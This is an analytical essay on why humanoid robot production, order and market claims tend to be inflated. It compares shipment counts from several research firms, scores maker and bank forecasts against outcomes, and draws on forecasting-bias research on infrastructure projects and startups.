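# Incentives that inflate humanoid robot production and market claims, and how to discount for them

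## What a humanoid robot claim says, and who makes it

A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, usually with a head, a torso and two arms, and its maker intends it to work in places built for people. The shape is appealing because customers do not have to rebuild a factory, shop or home around the machine. People who count humanoids disagree about which robots qualify. *Humanoid Robots* (2025), an infographic from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes two legs as typical. The IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a questionnaire for companies, accepts wheels instead and lists autonomous operation separately from the required features.

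Whether wheeled robots count as humanoids may affect which company ranks first. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are both Chinese. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree has complained for months that AgiBot counts wheeled machines as humanoids. Unitree's published total of 18,000 robots built to date excludes them, and Unitree might still lead the market if only two-legged robots were counted. Totals can also combine robots of different sizes. CGTN (2026) reported that only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 robots that the research firm IDC credited to AgiBot for 2025 were full-size.

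The industry is small and growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the full year. Fortune (2026), citing China's industry ministry, reported that the country had over 140 manufacturers in 2025. The Chinese government has warned of a bubble.

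Investors and customers use figures like these, and so do researchers who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. A profitable new industry on the scale of smartphones would fall well short of the definition. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Forecasters look at robots because much paid work consists of moving and handling things, which software alone cannot do. The number of capable robots in use therefore bears on how soon AI could transform that part of the economy.

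### The ladder of quantities

A headline number about humanoids may refer to any of seven quantities, listed here roughly from the loosest to the most concrete. The right-hand column gives one year's figures for an invented firm, Northmoor Robotics.

| Quantity | What it counts | Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Total addressable market | The yearly revenue available if every potential customer bought | $500 billion |
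| Capacity | The robots a factory could make in a year at its design rate | 10,000 |
| Target | The robots that management aims to make or sell by a given date | 2,000 |
| Order | The robots that buyers have committed to purchase, under anything from a binding contract to a non-binding letter of intent | 3,000 |
| Production | The robots that came off the line | 700 |
| Shipment | The robots sent to a buyer, whatever the buyer then does with them | 600 |
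| Productive deployment | The robots doing work that someone would otherwise pay for, as opposed to research, data collection, display or a trial | 40 |

Northmoor's factory has the floor space and machines to build 10,000 robots a year, but it lacks the parts and the buyers to run at that rate. Of its 3,000 orders, 2,400 come from a framework agreement with a logistics group that owes nothing if it takes no robots. The firm built 700 robots and kept 100 for its own tests. Of the 600 it shipped, 300 went to university and company laboratories, 150 to centres that record movements as training data for AI, and 110 to exhibition halls and event organisers. The remaining 40 carry boxes in a warehouse, work the owner would otherwise pay people to do. Northmoor can truthfully announce "capacity of 10,000", "orders for 3,000", "600 shipped" and "40 at work", all for the same year. A reader who mistakes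 capacity for the number of robots at work overestimates that number by a factor of 250.

Real claims show similar gaps at every level. Money figures are the least precise. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) puts the 2035 market at $750 billion in the consultancy's optimistic scenario, while *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, projects about $15 billion, on shipments of just over 700,000 robots for real-world use. Capacity has been a poor guide to output in new kinds of plant. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a Rand Corporation study of 44 pioneering chemical plants, which found that about half were still producing at less than 75 percent of their design capacity a year after start-up. As for targets, the Chinese maker UBTECH raised its 2026 guidance for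 one product line, the Walker S, to 5,000 robots, while Counterpoint Research put the firm's deliveries of all its humanoids in the first half at around a thousand.

Who places an order matters as much as how the contract is worded. Morgan Stanley estimates, as reported in Fortune, that Chinese buyers placed more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million) of orders in 2025, many of them from state-owned enterprises. An order from a part-owner is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer, and Wang expects near-term customers to include many firms with capital or supply-chain ties to the robot makers.

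Shipments are easier to count, but the terms are used loosely here too. In January 2026 Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported Counterpoint's estimate of 16,000 humanoid "installations" for 2025. In August Counterpoint described its forecast of 50,000 shipments for 2026 as growth of 210 percent, which implies about 16,100 shipments in 2025, so the two words evidently referred to the same figure. The IFR uses "installation" more strictly, to mean the start of productive operation at the customer's site. But its questionnaire lets companies report shipments if they cannot supply installation figures, so a total from that survey could mix the two.

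The last drop, to robots in productive deployment, is the largest. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025. Wang estimated that around 10 percent of the robots produced that year were in real-world applications, most of them in small trials, so even fewer were in productive deployment.

WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, as saying that "industrial and commercial" applications took over 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. For the same half-year, Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13 percent and logistics at 5. The figures most likely differ because "commercial" includes stage shows. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's shares in more detail, and those for entertainment (33.6 percent), guiding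 the public (19), manufacturing (12.8) and logistics (4.9) add up to about 70. AgiBot also uses the word broadly. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), the company's examples of "commercial deployment" start with performances and end with data collection for AI training. Dancing robots do earn rental income, and a robot guide may replace a paid one, so some of these uses could count as productive, but they are weak evidence that robots can do factory work.

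### Who makes the claims

Five groups publish most of the numbers, and each gains something from a large one.

- **Startups** can ask investors for more money at a higher valuation.
- **Listed makers** can support a share price that rests on future robots more than on present sales.
- **Banks and research firms** attract clients, the banks for share trading and capital raising, the research firms for reports and subscriptions.
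- **Suppliers** of motors, gears, sensors and chips can present a small line of business to their own shareholders as the start of a large one.
- **Governments** can justify subsidies, draw investment to their territory and claim a lead over rivals.

The importance of each group differs by country. McKinsey counted about 50 companies worldwide that had raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids, roughly 20 of them in China and 15 in North America, according to O'Brien's *Even in Silicon Valley, skepticism looms over robots* (2025). The Chinese state also promotes robots, and IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that treats them as a main driver of economic growth.

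These groups also repeat one another's claims. The Shanghai city government's page about AgiBot, for example, repeats the company's account of itself and an optimistic forecast from Omdia, a research firm. Someone who later finds the same figures in a bank's report and a supplier's presentation may count four or five sources when there are only one or two.

Some claimants also gain from lower numbers. Unitree, for example, gains if the people counting robots adopt a definition that shrinks AgiBot's total. "Incentive bias" therefore means the part of a claim's error that exists because the claimant gains from a higher or lower number.

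### Four causes of a forecast that proves too high

Research on railways, roads and tunnels provides the best-developed explanation of why forecasts tend to be too high, because scholars in those fields can compare predictions with decades of outcomes. Four of the causes it identifies also matter for robots.

The first is deliberate inflation, in which the claimant knows a more realistic number but states a higher one because they benefit from it. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has studied large projects for decades, calls this strategic misrepresentation. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), he draws on interviews with British transport planners. One said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to communicate them because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

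Sincere optimism produces the same kind of error. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, psychology students, who had no investors to persuade, took an average of 55 days to finish their theses, 22 more than they had predicted.

Selection can skew forecasts through who makes them and which ones get published. The research project AI Impacts has examined both effects in forecasts of human-level AI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts* says that optimistic people are more likely to enter a field. It found that researchers working on artificial general intelligence gave median dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, though it acknowledges that greater expertise might explain some of the gap. Bold predictions are also more likely to be published, because people seldom write books about why little will change soon. *Publication biases toward shorter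 predictions* compares public statements with surveys and puts this second effect at less than a decade. Both biases plausibly affect robot forecasts too, but these estimates are for AI and don't show how large the effects are in robotics.

Honest error is what remains: the forecaster had no slant, and the future turned out differently.

Researchers disagree about how to tell these causes apart. Flyvbjerg argued that honest errors should scatter around zero, and that errors in rail forecasts plainly do not. Traffic forecasts were too high for nine out of ten rail projects, on average by 105.6 percent, and did not improve over 30 years. Road forecasts were too low about as often as too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to funding, since rail promoters compete for discretionary grants while road funds are usually allocated in blocks.

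Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, answered that selection alone can produce such a pattern. Let X be a project's true outcome and Y its forecast, and suppose forecasts are right on average, so the expected value of Y − X is zero. Decision-makers who favour projects with a high Y will pick more of those where chance pushed Y above X, so the expected value of Y − X among the chosen projects is positive.

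Suppose five robot makers will each ship 1,000 robots next year, and honest analysts predict 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400. The average prediction is right. If editors print only predictions above 1,100, readers see an average of 1,300, which is 30 percent too high. If editors raise the cutoff to 1,300, readers see only the 1,400, which is 40 percent too high.

Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, but they object to inferring it from the bias alone. They are right, because fiercer competition for grants would strengthen selection as well as the temptation to lie, so even the contrast between rail and road fits both explanations. The interviews are better evidence of deceit than the statistics.

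Changing incentives addresses only some of these causes. It curbs deliberate inflation, because a promoter who must share the cost of a missed forecast, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend, has less reason to pad the number. It does much less to reduce sincere optimism, because the claimant already believes the number. Small entrepreneurs who own most of their company bear the cost of their own misjudgement, yet a third of them regard success as certain, in a population where over 80 percent fail. Frequent, unmistakable feedback, like the feedback weather forecasters receive, reduces optimism more than penalties do. Selection bias remains even when every claimant is honest and level-headed, and the remedy is to change whom one asks or which answers one prints. Reducing honest error requires better data and methods.

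Humanoid makers have a new product, little feedback and a great deal to gain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect the largest errors where optimism and deception combine. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg later proposed that deception usually dominates in big projects of high strategic importance and optimism in small ones. It is unclear whether this carries over from railways to robots.

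A strong motive to exaggerate weakens a claim as evidence but does not show that the claim is false. A maker would like to announce a full order book whether or not it has one. If it would say so either way, the reader learns nothing about the order book from the announcement and should rely on other evidence. Interested parties also sometimes guess low. Morgan Stanley stands to earn more from a lively market in robot shares, yet it forecast 28,000 Chinese shipments for 2026 until it raised the figure to 50,000 around the middle of the year, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). By Counterpoint's count, makers worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese, had already shipped 22,000 by then.

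## Checking past claims against counted robots

Correcting a claim for bias makes sense only if similar claims were too high in the past. Checking this requires past forecasts and a reliable count of actual robots. Several organisations count humanoid robots, but for 2025 the highest total is more than two and a half times the lowest.

### Five counts for 2025

The lowest figure comes from the IFR, whose members include robot makers and national industry associations. It found that makers sold about 7,000 humanoids in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Omdia put the total at about 13,000, as TechNode reported, and Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated 16,000. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gives just over 18,000. UBS analysts counted about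 18,600, according to From the Trenches World Report (2026), a blog that quotes their note at length.

The table splits the four larger totals between the two biggest makers and everyone else. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from published market shares.

| Counter | World total, 2025 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 3,600 |
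| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 5,100 | 4,300 | 6,600 |
| IDC | 18,000 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 7,800 |
| UBS | 18,600 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 8,600 |

All four nearly agree on AgiBot. IDC's total exceeds Omdia's by 5,000, and the smaller makers account for more than four-fifths of that difference. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) lists IDC's estimates for these makers: Leju and two other Chinese firms shipped around 1,000 robots each, four more shipped between 400 and 1,000 each, and another six shipped more than 100 each. An analyst who overlooks a dozen firms of this size will undercount the market by thousands of robots.

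Research firms also differ over what to include. IDC counts wheeled humanoids. Counterpoint Research credited Tesla with nearly 5 percent of installations, or just under 800 robots, while IDC described Tesla's robot as still in internal testing. Omdia, as cited in Fortune, credited Tesla with a few hundred shipments at most. The firms probably disagree about whether to count robots that a company makes and keeps for its own use.

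Timing also matters because Omdia published its figures early. TechNode described Omdia's total as the number it expected for the year. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, had reported the figures by 9 January and described AgiBot's as an estimate.

Omdia may have undercounted Unitree's shipments because it published early. Its January estimate was 4,200, but Unitree announced more than 5,500, about 30 percent higher, as CGTN reported. A looser definition cannot explain the gap, because the company's figure excludes wheeled and dual-arm models, according to TMTPost's *Unitree Robotics Ships Over 5,500 Humanoid Robots in 2025* (2026). Unitree did have a reason to want a high figure, because it was preparing for a stock market listing. But by June, Fortune was citing an Omdia figure of more than 5,000, which suggests that the January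 estimate was too low. This is only weak confirmation, because Omdia may have adopted the company's number.

Production figures offer a rough check on the IDC and UBS shipment totals. Wang put worldwide production in 2025 at more than 20,000 humanoids. Unitree built over 6,000 and shipped over 5,500, or about eleven in twelve. If other makers shipped the same share, about 18,300 of 20,000 robots would have shipped, which is close to both totals.

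One widely repeated figure seems to come from confusing Chinese makers' share of robot shipments with the share that went to customers in China. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports, citing the Xinhua news agency, that Chinese producers shipped 14,400 robots in 2025, roughly eight in ten worldwide. That implies a world total of 18,000, the same as IDC's. But IDC attributes 95 percent of shipments to Chinese makers, or about 17,100 robots. Eight in ten is closer to the share that went to customers in China, which Wang puts at about 75 percent and Counterpoint at more than 80.

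The IFR's 7,000 is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others, because by every other count AgiBot and Unitree alone shipped more than that. Scope explains part of the gap. The IFR leaves out consumer and military humanoids and classifies medical robots separately. Bumi, which the Chinese maker Noetix sells for less than $1,600, would probably count as a consumer robot. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes autonomous operation as a requirement, but the IFR's questionnaire does not. If the IFR applied such a rule strictly, it would not count remote-controlled stage robots. Research robots do not explain the gap, since the IFR's total includes many of them.

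Suppliers that did not respond may explain the rest. The IFR invited all humanoid suppliers to complete its questionnaire by 9 March 2026, but answering was voluntary. It offered participants free statistics and told them that its data would help in marketing and in negotiations with investors. It also promised never to reveal a company's data or rank companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether AgiBot or Unitree answered. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) notes that Reuters saw the data before publication, so the figure could still change. The 7,000 is more useful as a minimum for sales to organisations than as a rival estimate of the whole market. The best-supported range for all shipments is 16,000 to 18,600.

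Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work. The buyers included research institutions and companies generating data to improve AI models. Carmakers, among the main early adopters, were running pilots with fewer than ten robots per plant, or sometimes a few tens. By comparison, customers installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024.

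### Counts for 2026

For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 robots (GDN Online, 2026) and Counterpoint Research just over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Small makers again cause much of the disagreement. Without AgiBot and Unitree, Smart Analytics' total falls to about 4,800, Counterpoint's to 5,300 and IDC's to 11,400. The firms no longer agree on the leaders' counts either. Counterpoint credits Unitree with more than 7,000 robots and IDC with only about 5,000.

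The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry body, claims more than any of them. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), it puts shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000, a fifth more than IDC's total for the whole world. The alliance was set up to find uses for humanoids, so it gains from a large number, and nobody can check this one without a breakdown by maker.

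Global Times coverage shows that AgiBot was citing Counterpoint when it claimed 9,700 robots in the half-year, so AgiBot's claim does not independently confirm Counterpoint's figure.

The latest count, reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, is Counterpoint's figure of more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. The year's total will be about 54,000 if makers ship as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third, and about 62,000 if they ship 50% more.

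Unitree's accounts give some reason for caution about these totals. Counterpoint's figures imply that the company shipped about 11,200 humanoids in nine months, twice its own total for all of 2025. Yet Global Times reports that its revenue in those months was only 56 percent higher than a year earlier. Lower prices could explain much of the difference, since IDC found that the average price of a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Slower sales of robot dogs, Unitree's older business, could explain more. Still, the accounts fit IDC's lower figure for Unitree more easily than Counterpoint's.

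### Forecasts against outcomes

Two of the best-known targets came from American makers. Elon Musk told Tesla staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus humanoids that year and around 50,000 in 2026. Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse robot Digit, announced a factory in 2023 and expected capacity for hundreds of robots in the first year. In China, Unitree set a target of 10,000 to 20,000 shipments for 2026, according to *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

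UBS expected demand for 30,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, with 35,000 in its bull case and 40,000 in a "blue-sky" case. Bank of America expected 90,000 worldwide, a figure Reuters was still quoting in September. Morgan Stanley forecast 28,000 and then 50,000 for China alone, as Liao reported.

The table sets these claims, and three others from 2026, against the latest counts. Nine-month figures rest on Counterpoint's totals and market shares.

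| Claimant | Claim | Count so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot makers** | | | |
| Tesla | 5,000 built in 2025 | Fewer than 800 | More than six times too high |
| Tesla | About 50,000 built in 2026 | Fewer than 650 in the first half | Far too high |
| Agility | Capacity for hundreds in a factory's first year | Tens shipped in 2025 | Too high if read as output |
| Unitree | 10,000 to 20,000 shipped in 2026 | About 11,200 in nine months | Within the range |
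| UBTECH | 5,000 of its Walker S line in 2026 | About 4,100 humanoids of all types in nine months | Open |
| **Banks** | | | |
| UBS | 30,000 worldwide in 2026 | 38,000 in nine months | Too low |
| Morgan Stanley | 28,000 for China in 2026 | 30,000 to 36,000 in nine months | Too low |
| Morgan Stanley, revised mid-year | 50,000 for China in 2026 | 30,000 to 36,000 in nine months | Open |
| Bank of America | 90,000 worldwide in 2026 | 38,000 in nine months | Almost certainly too high |
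| **Research firms** | | | |
| Counterpoint, August | More than 50,000 worldwide in 2026 | 38,000 in nine months | On course |
| Smart Analytics, August | About 60,000 worldwide in 2026 | 19,100 in the first half | Open |

Tesla missed its targets by too much for any choice of definition to explain the gap. Even the most generous count for 2025 is 800 robots. Tesla was not among the five largest makers on Counterpoint's list for the first half of 2026, so it must have shipped fewer than the 650 robots shipped by the fifth. Musk hoped Tesla would build 50,000 robots in 2026, which is more than all makers together shipped in nine months. By the time of UBS's note, Tesla planned to start its main production line only at the end of that year.

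Agility's case is less clear, because the company was describing capacity. Its factory may well have been able to build hundreds of robots, and IDC's count of tens covers a later year than Agility's claim did. A reader who took the claim as a sales forecast would have overestimated sales by perhaps a factor of ten.

Chinese makers have come much closer to their targets. By Counterpoint's count, Unitree had passed the bottom of its target range by the end of September, though at IDC's lower rate it would still have been short. The article that reports the target appeared in late November and does not say when Unitree set it, and a target set late in the year is easy to meet. UBTECH looks less likely to meet its Walker S target. Its third-quarter shipments were about three times those of the first half, but part of the increase came from a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and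 exhibitions, which do not count towards that target.

UBS's forecast was clearly too low. By the end of September, Counterpoint's count had passed UBS's base and bull cases. UBS counted about 16 percent more robots than Counterpoint did in 2025. If the same ratio holds in 2026, the miss is larger, because UBS's own method would give about 44,000 robots for the nine months, which is more than its blue-sky case.

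Scoring Morgan Stanley's forecast of 28,000 robots for China requires choosing whether to count by maker or by buyer. IDC found that Chinese makers shipped 95 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half and that Chinese customers received about 78 percent. Applying those shares to Counterpoint's 38,000 gives about 36,000 robots by maker and 30,000 by buyer, both above the forecast with a quarter of the year left. According to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), the bank counted only external sales and left out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for internal use. Some of the 38,000 may fall outside that scope, but probably too few to bring the full-year total down to 28,000.

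Whether the revised forecast of 50,000 proves accurate depends much more on what "China" means. If it means Chinese makers, they need to ship about 14,000 robots in the fourth quarter to reach the forecast, slightly fewer than in the third. If it means Chinese buyers, they need to receive about 20,000, about 60 percent more than in the third. Morgan Stanley made this forecast with half the year already over, and Counterpoint and Smart Analytics made theirs in August, so these forecasts deserve less credit for accuracy than they would have in January.

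Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 erred in the other direction. Even on IDC's count, the highest from a research firm, makers shipped 25,000 robots in the first half and would have to ship 65,000 in the second, 2.6 times as many, to reach that total. On Counterpoint's count of 22,000, they would have to ship 3.1 times as many. The forecast looks worse after the third quarter, since makers would now have to ship 52,000 robots in the fourth, more than three times as many as in the third. The bank may use a broader definition than the research firms, but even on the Chinese alliance's count of 30,000, second-half shipments would have to be double those of the first half.

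Order claims were vaguely worded, but later shipments were large enough to cover them. Tarre reports an IDC estimate that buyers had ordered more than 35,000 humanoids in total by the end of 2025. Subtracting the 18,000 shipped that year leaves about 17,000 still to deliver, and makers shipped more than that in the next six months. This does not show that the order book was sound, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those shipments filled old orders and how many filled new ones.

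Two American makers announced numbers far above what they delivered, while two of the three banks underestimated the year ahead. Applying one discount to every claim would therefore make some forecasts worse. Halving UBS's forecast of 30,000, for example, gives 15,000, fewer robots than UBS counted for the previous year.

Forecasts for later years have no outcomes yet. For 2030, Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 shipments a year in China, Smart Analytics about half a million worldwide and Bank of America 1.2 million. Starting from roughly 60,000 in 2026, reaching half a million would take growth of about 70 percent a year for four years, and reaching 1.2 million would require shipments to more than double every year. Koetsier reports that IDC forecast 510,000 in April 2026 and had raised that to 750,000 by the end of September. The increase of 240,000 is about four times the number of robots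 makers are likely to ship in 2026. When forecasters revise a number that much within six months, their accuracy over one year is weak evidence of their accuracy over four. Estimates for 2035, and RBC Capital Markets' estimate of a $9 trillion addressable market by 2050, which Ngo cites, will take even longer to test.

### Limits of the sample

Eleven claims from nine organisations are too few to give a reliable average error for any type of claimant. The claims are also not independent. UBS and Morgan Stanley were both too low because Chinese shipments grew faster in 2026 than most people expected, with government support behind much of the growth. Their two errors are therefore closer to one observation. If demand had collapsed that year, both would have looked too optimistic.

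The sample is also selective. Journalists repeat striking targets, and they kept repeating Musk's because they were so large. A startup that promised 50 robots and delivered 45 would not appear in the table. The table also does not separate the effect of being a robot maker from the effect of being American, since both clear misses by makers came from the United States, and it contains no claims by parts suppliers or governments.

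Most importantly, the table measures only shipments. Some forecasts were too low because makers shipped more robots than predicted, but many of the extra robots went to places where productive deployment is rare. According to IT之家, parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, far more than in any of the carmakers' pilots that Bieller described. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said that manufacturing and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

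Laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier, according to IDC figures reported by Koetsier. The remainder includes shops and tourist sites as well as factories, so it is an upper limit on industrial use and a poor measure of productive deployment. UBS's analysts underestimated shipments, but they also predicted that, whatever the 2026 total, only a small proportion of robots would complete simple tasks autonomously outside entertainment and robot training, and nothing in the counts so far contradicts that prediction.

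Counterpoint Research was much more optimistic about industrial use. In January 2026, it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027. By its own count, manufacturing and logistics together accounted for 18 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026.

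## Reading claims made while a startup is raising money

Agility Robotics was a private startup in need of money when it made a factory claim that ran well ahead of its sales. In July 2024 it planned to roll out hundreds of its Digit robots and then thousands the following year, with a later goal of 10,000 (Fortune, 2024). Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, also said the company was raising another round of capital. Agility's net sales for 2025 were $1.8 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That is about the price of nine robots at the $200,000 Agility plans to charge for its next model.

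### How a funding round raises the number

A young robot maker spends far more than it earns. Agility, for example, had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in private companies, cover such losses in instalments called rounds, and each round sets a new price for the company. If a startup raises $100 million at a valuation of $400 million before the deal, the new investors receive 20 percent of the shares. At a valuation of $900 million, they receive only 10 percent. Founders and earlier investors therefore keep more of the company if a forecast supports the higher price, and the forecast's target date usually falls after the startup has received the money.

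Venture funds also depend on a few very large successes. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups and 19 fail, the last must return $200 million for the fund to break even. So a small chance of enormous sales can be worth more to the fund than a good chance of modest sales.

Suppose a startup has a 5 percent chance of selling 1,000,000 robots a year and a 95 percent chance of selling 2,000. Its mean sales are 0.05 × 1,000,000 + 0.95 × 2,000 = 51,900 robots a year. Its median, the middle result if its future were replayed many times, is 2,000. A rival that is certain to sell 10,000 has a much lower mean but a median five times as high. If profits rise in step with sales, a fund should prefer the first startup. Its founder can honestly pitch a million robots a year, because that outcome is the reason to invest. But a forecaster who uses that figure has a 95 percent chance of overestimating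 sales by a factor of 500.

The mean is also easy to inflate. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent nearly doubles it, to 101,800, and nobody can check such a probability in advance. But a forecast for the whole industry has to account for unlikely successes. With ten startups like this one, the chance that at least one reaches a million is about 40 percent if their outcomes are independent, although the median total is only 20,000. Real robot makers compete for the same customers and need the same technical advances, so their outcomes are not independent.

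Rivals' targets add to the pressure. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, aims to build 12,000 robots a year on its first line and has planned its supply chain for 100,000 over four years, according to *Figure AI*, from the small trade site Robotics Press. A competitor that promised 2,000 a year would look timid beside it, even if 2,000 were the better forecast. This is an inference from the incentives, but some investors say they reward ambition. UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game* quotes one who typically wants growth of more than 50 percent a year and prefers more ambitious entrepreneurs.

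Investors then choose among the pitches, which adds the selection bias that Eliasson and Fosgerau described. Funded startups can afford factories and publicity, so the public hears their numbers more often than those of startups that failed to raise money.

### Evidence from other startups

The best data come from firms that went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money from the public and then merges with a private business. In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) found that 80 percent of these mergers came with financial projections extending nearly four years ahead on average. Firms met or beat 35 percent of the 152 revenue forecasts that the researchers could compare with actual revenue.

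Forecasts were less accurate when they covered later years or projected faster growth. The online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* reports that firms met 42 percent of forecasts one year ahead, 21 percent at two years and 10 percent at three, though only ten forecasts reached that far. Among the quarter of forecasts with the fastest projected growth, firms met 18 percent, and revenue fell short by an average of 34 percent.

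Most misses were small, however. Median revenue was 4 percent below forecast, and a minority of very large misses raised the average shortfall to 14 percent. This helps explain why SPACInsider (2021), a data firm serving the SPAC industry, looked at mergers completed in 2020 and denied that companies were drastically over-projecting. It checked revenue for that year, and the largest errors come in later years.

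Many long forecasts had not yet come due, so Blankespoor and colleagues also compared projected growth with the growth other firms had achieved. SPAC targets projected average revenue growth of 116 percent a year, while firms that had recently listed in the ordinary way achieved 41 percent. Over five years, those rates would multiply revenue by about 47 and 5.6, roughly an eightfold difference. A few extreme projections raise the average. At the median rates in the appendix, 48 and 24 percent, the five-year difference is a factor of 2.4.

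Among firms with no revenue, the group closest to a humanoid startup, those merging with SPACs projected median revenue of $931 million in their fifth year. Firms that had listed conventionally without revenue earned a median of $1 million in their fifth year. The second group probably includes many drug developers, which can take a decade to sell anything, so the ratio between the two figures is too extreme to use as a discount for robots.

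Firms' behavior after the mergers is better evidence that fundraising itself affects what they say. In the following year, only 38 percent gave any guidance, and it covered an average of 0.61 years. The same managers knew more about their business by then, yet most stopped publishing long forecasts. This suggests that they published the earlier ones to win support for the deal, though it does not prove that they disbelieved them.

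Some of the pressure is specific to SPACs. Their sponsors have two years to complete a deal in which they hold an outsize stake, according to the Foster School of Business. American regulators increased the legal risk of SPAC projections in January 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues found a similar pattern in private firms backed by venture capital, which lack those features. The firms' one-year forecasts overstated profits by an average of 35 percent and their five-year forecasts by 122 percent, though their forecasts of next year's revenue were slightly too low, according to IESE Insight's summary of the study, *Profiting from prediction bias*.

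The errors were larger where outsiders had trouble valuing a firm's assets. Biotechnology firms overstated fifth-year revenue by 305 percent, so they earned about a quarter of what they forecast, while retailers' forecasts were only 3 percent too high. A humanoid startup falls between the two. Outsiders can inspect its factory, but most of its value rests on software that does not yet work well enough. Its five-year targets therefore deserve much more suspicion than its plans for the next twelve months.

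Headline valuations also tend to overstate what a startup is worth. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, used legal filings to value 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported figures averaged 48 percent above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. The error comes from multiplying a company's total number of shares by the price of the newest ones, which usually carry protections that the others lack.

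Suppose a startup has 90 million ordinary shares and sells 10 million new ones at $10 each, promising the buyers that they will get their money back first if the company is sold. The press reports a valuation of $1 billion. If the ordinary shares are worth only $6.40 because their owners would be paid after the new investors, the whole company is worth $676 million, and the reported valuation is 48 percent too high.

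This result concerns share prices, so it does not supply a discount for robot counts, but it does weaken the common inference from share prices to robot numbers. Figure's $39 billion valuation, reported by GeekWire, does not show that investors expect enough robot sales to justify that sum. They may have paid partly for protection against failure and partly for a small chance of a huge market.

### Figure's robots at BMW

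Figure announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024. In February 2025 its founder, Brett Adcock, wrote that Figure had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. The same month, Reuters reported that the company was trying to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation close to $40 billion.

Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, asked BMW what Figure's fleet was doing. A BMW spokesman said one Figure robot worked in the South Carolina plant at any given time, practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. He would not say whether BMW had several robots taking turns. During March the work moved into live production, still with one robot, whose only task was lifting sheet-metal parts from a container onto a fixture for welding.

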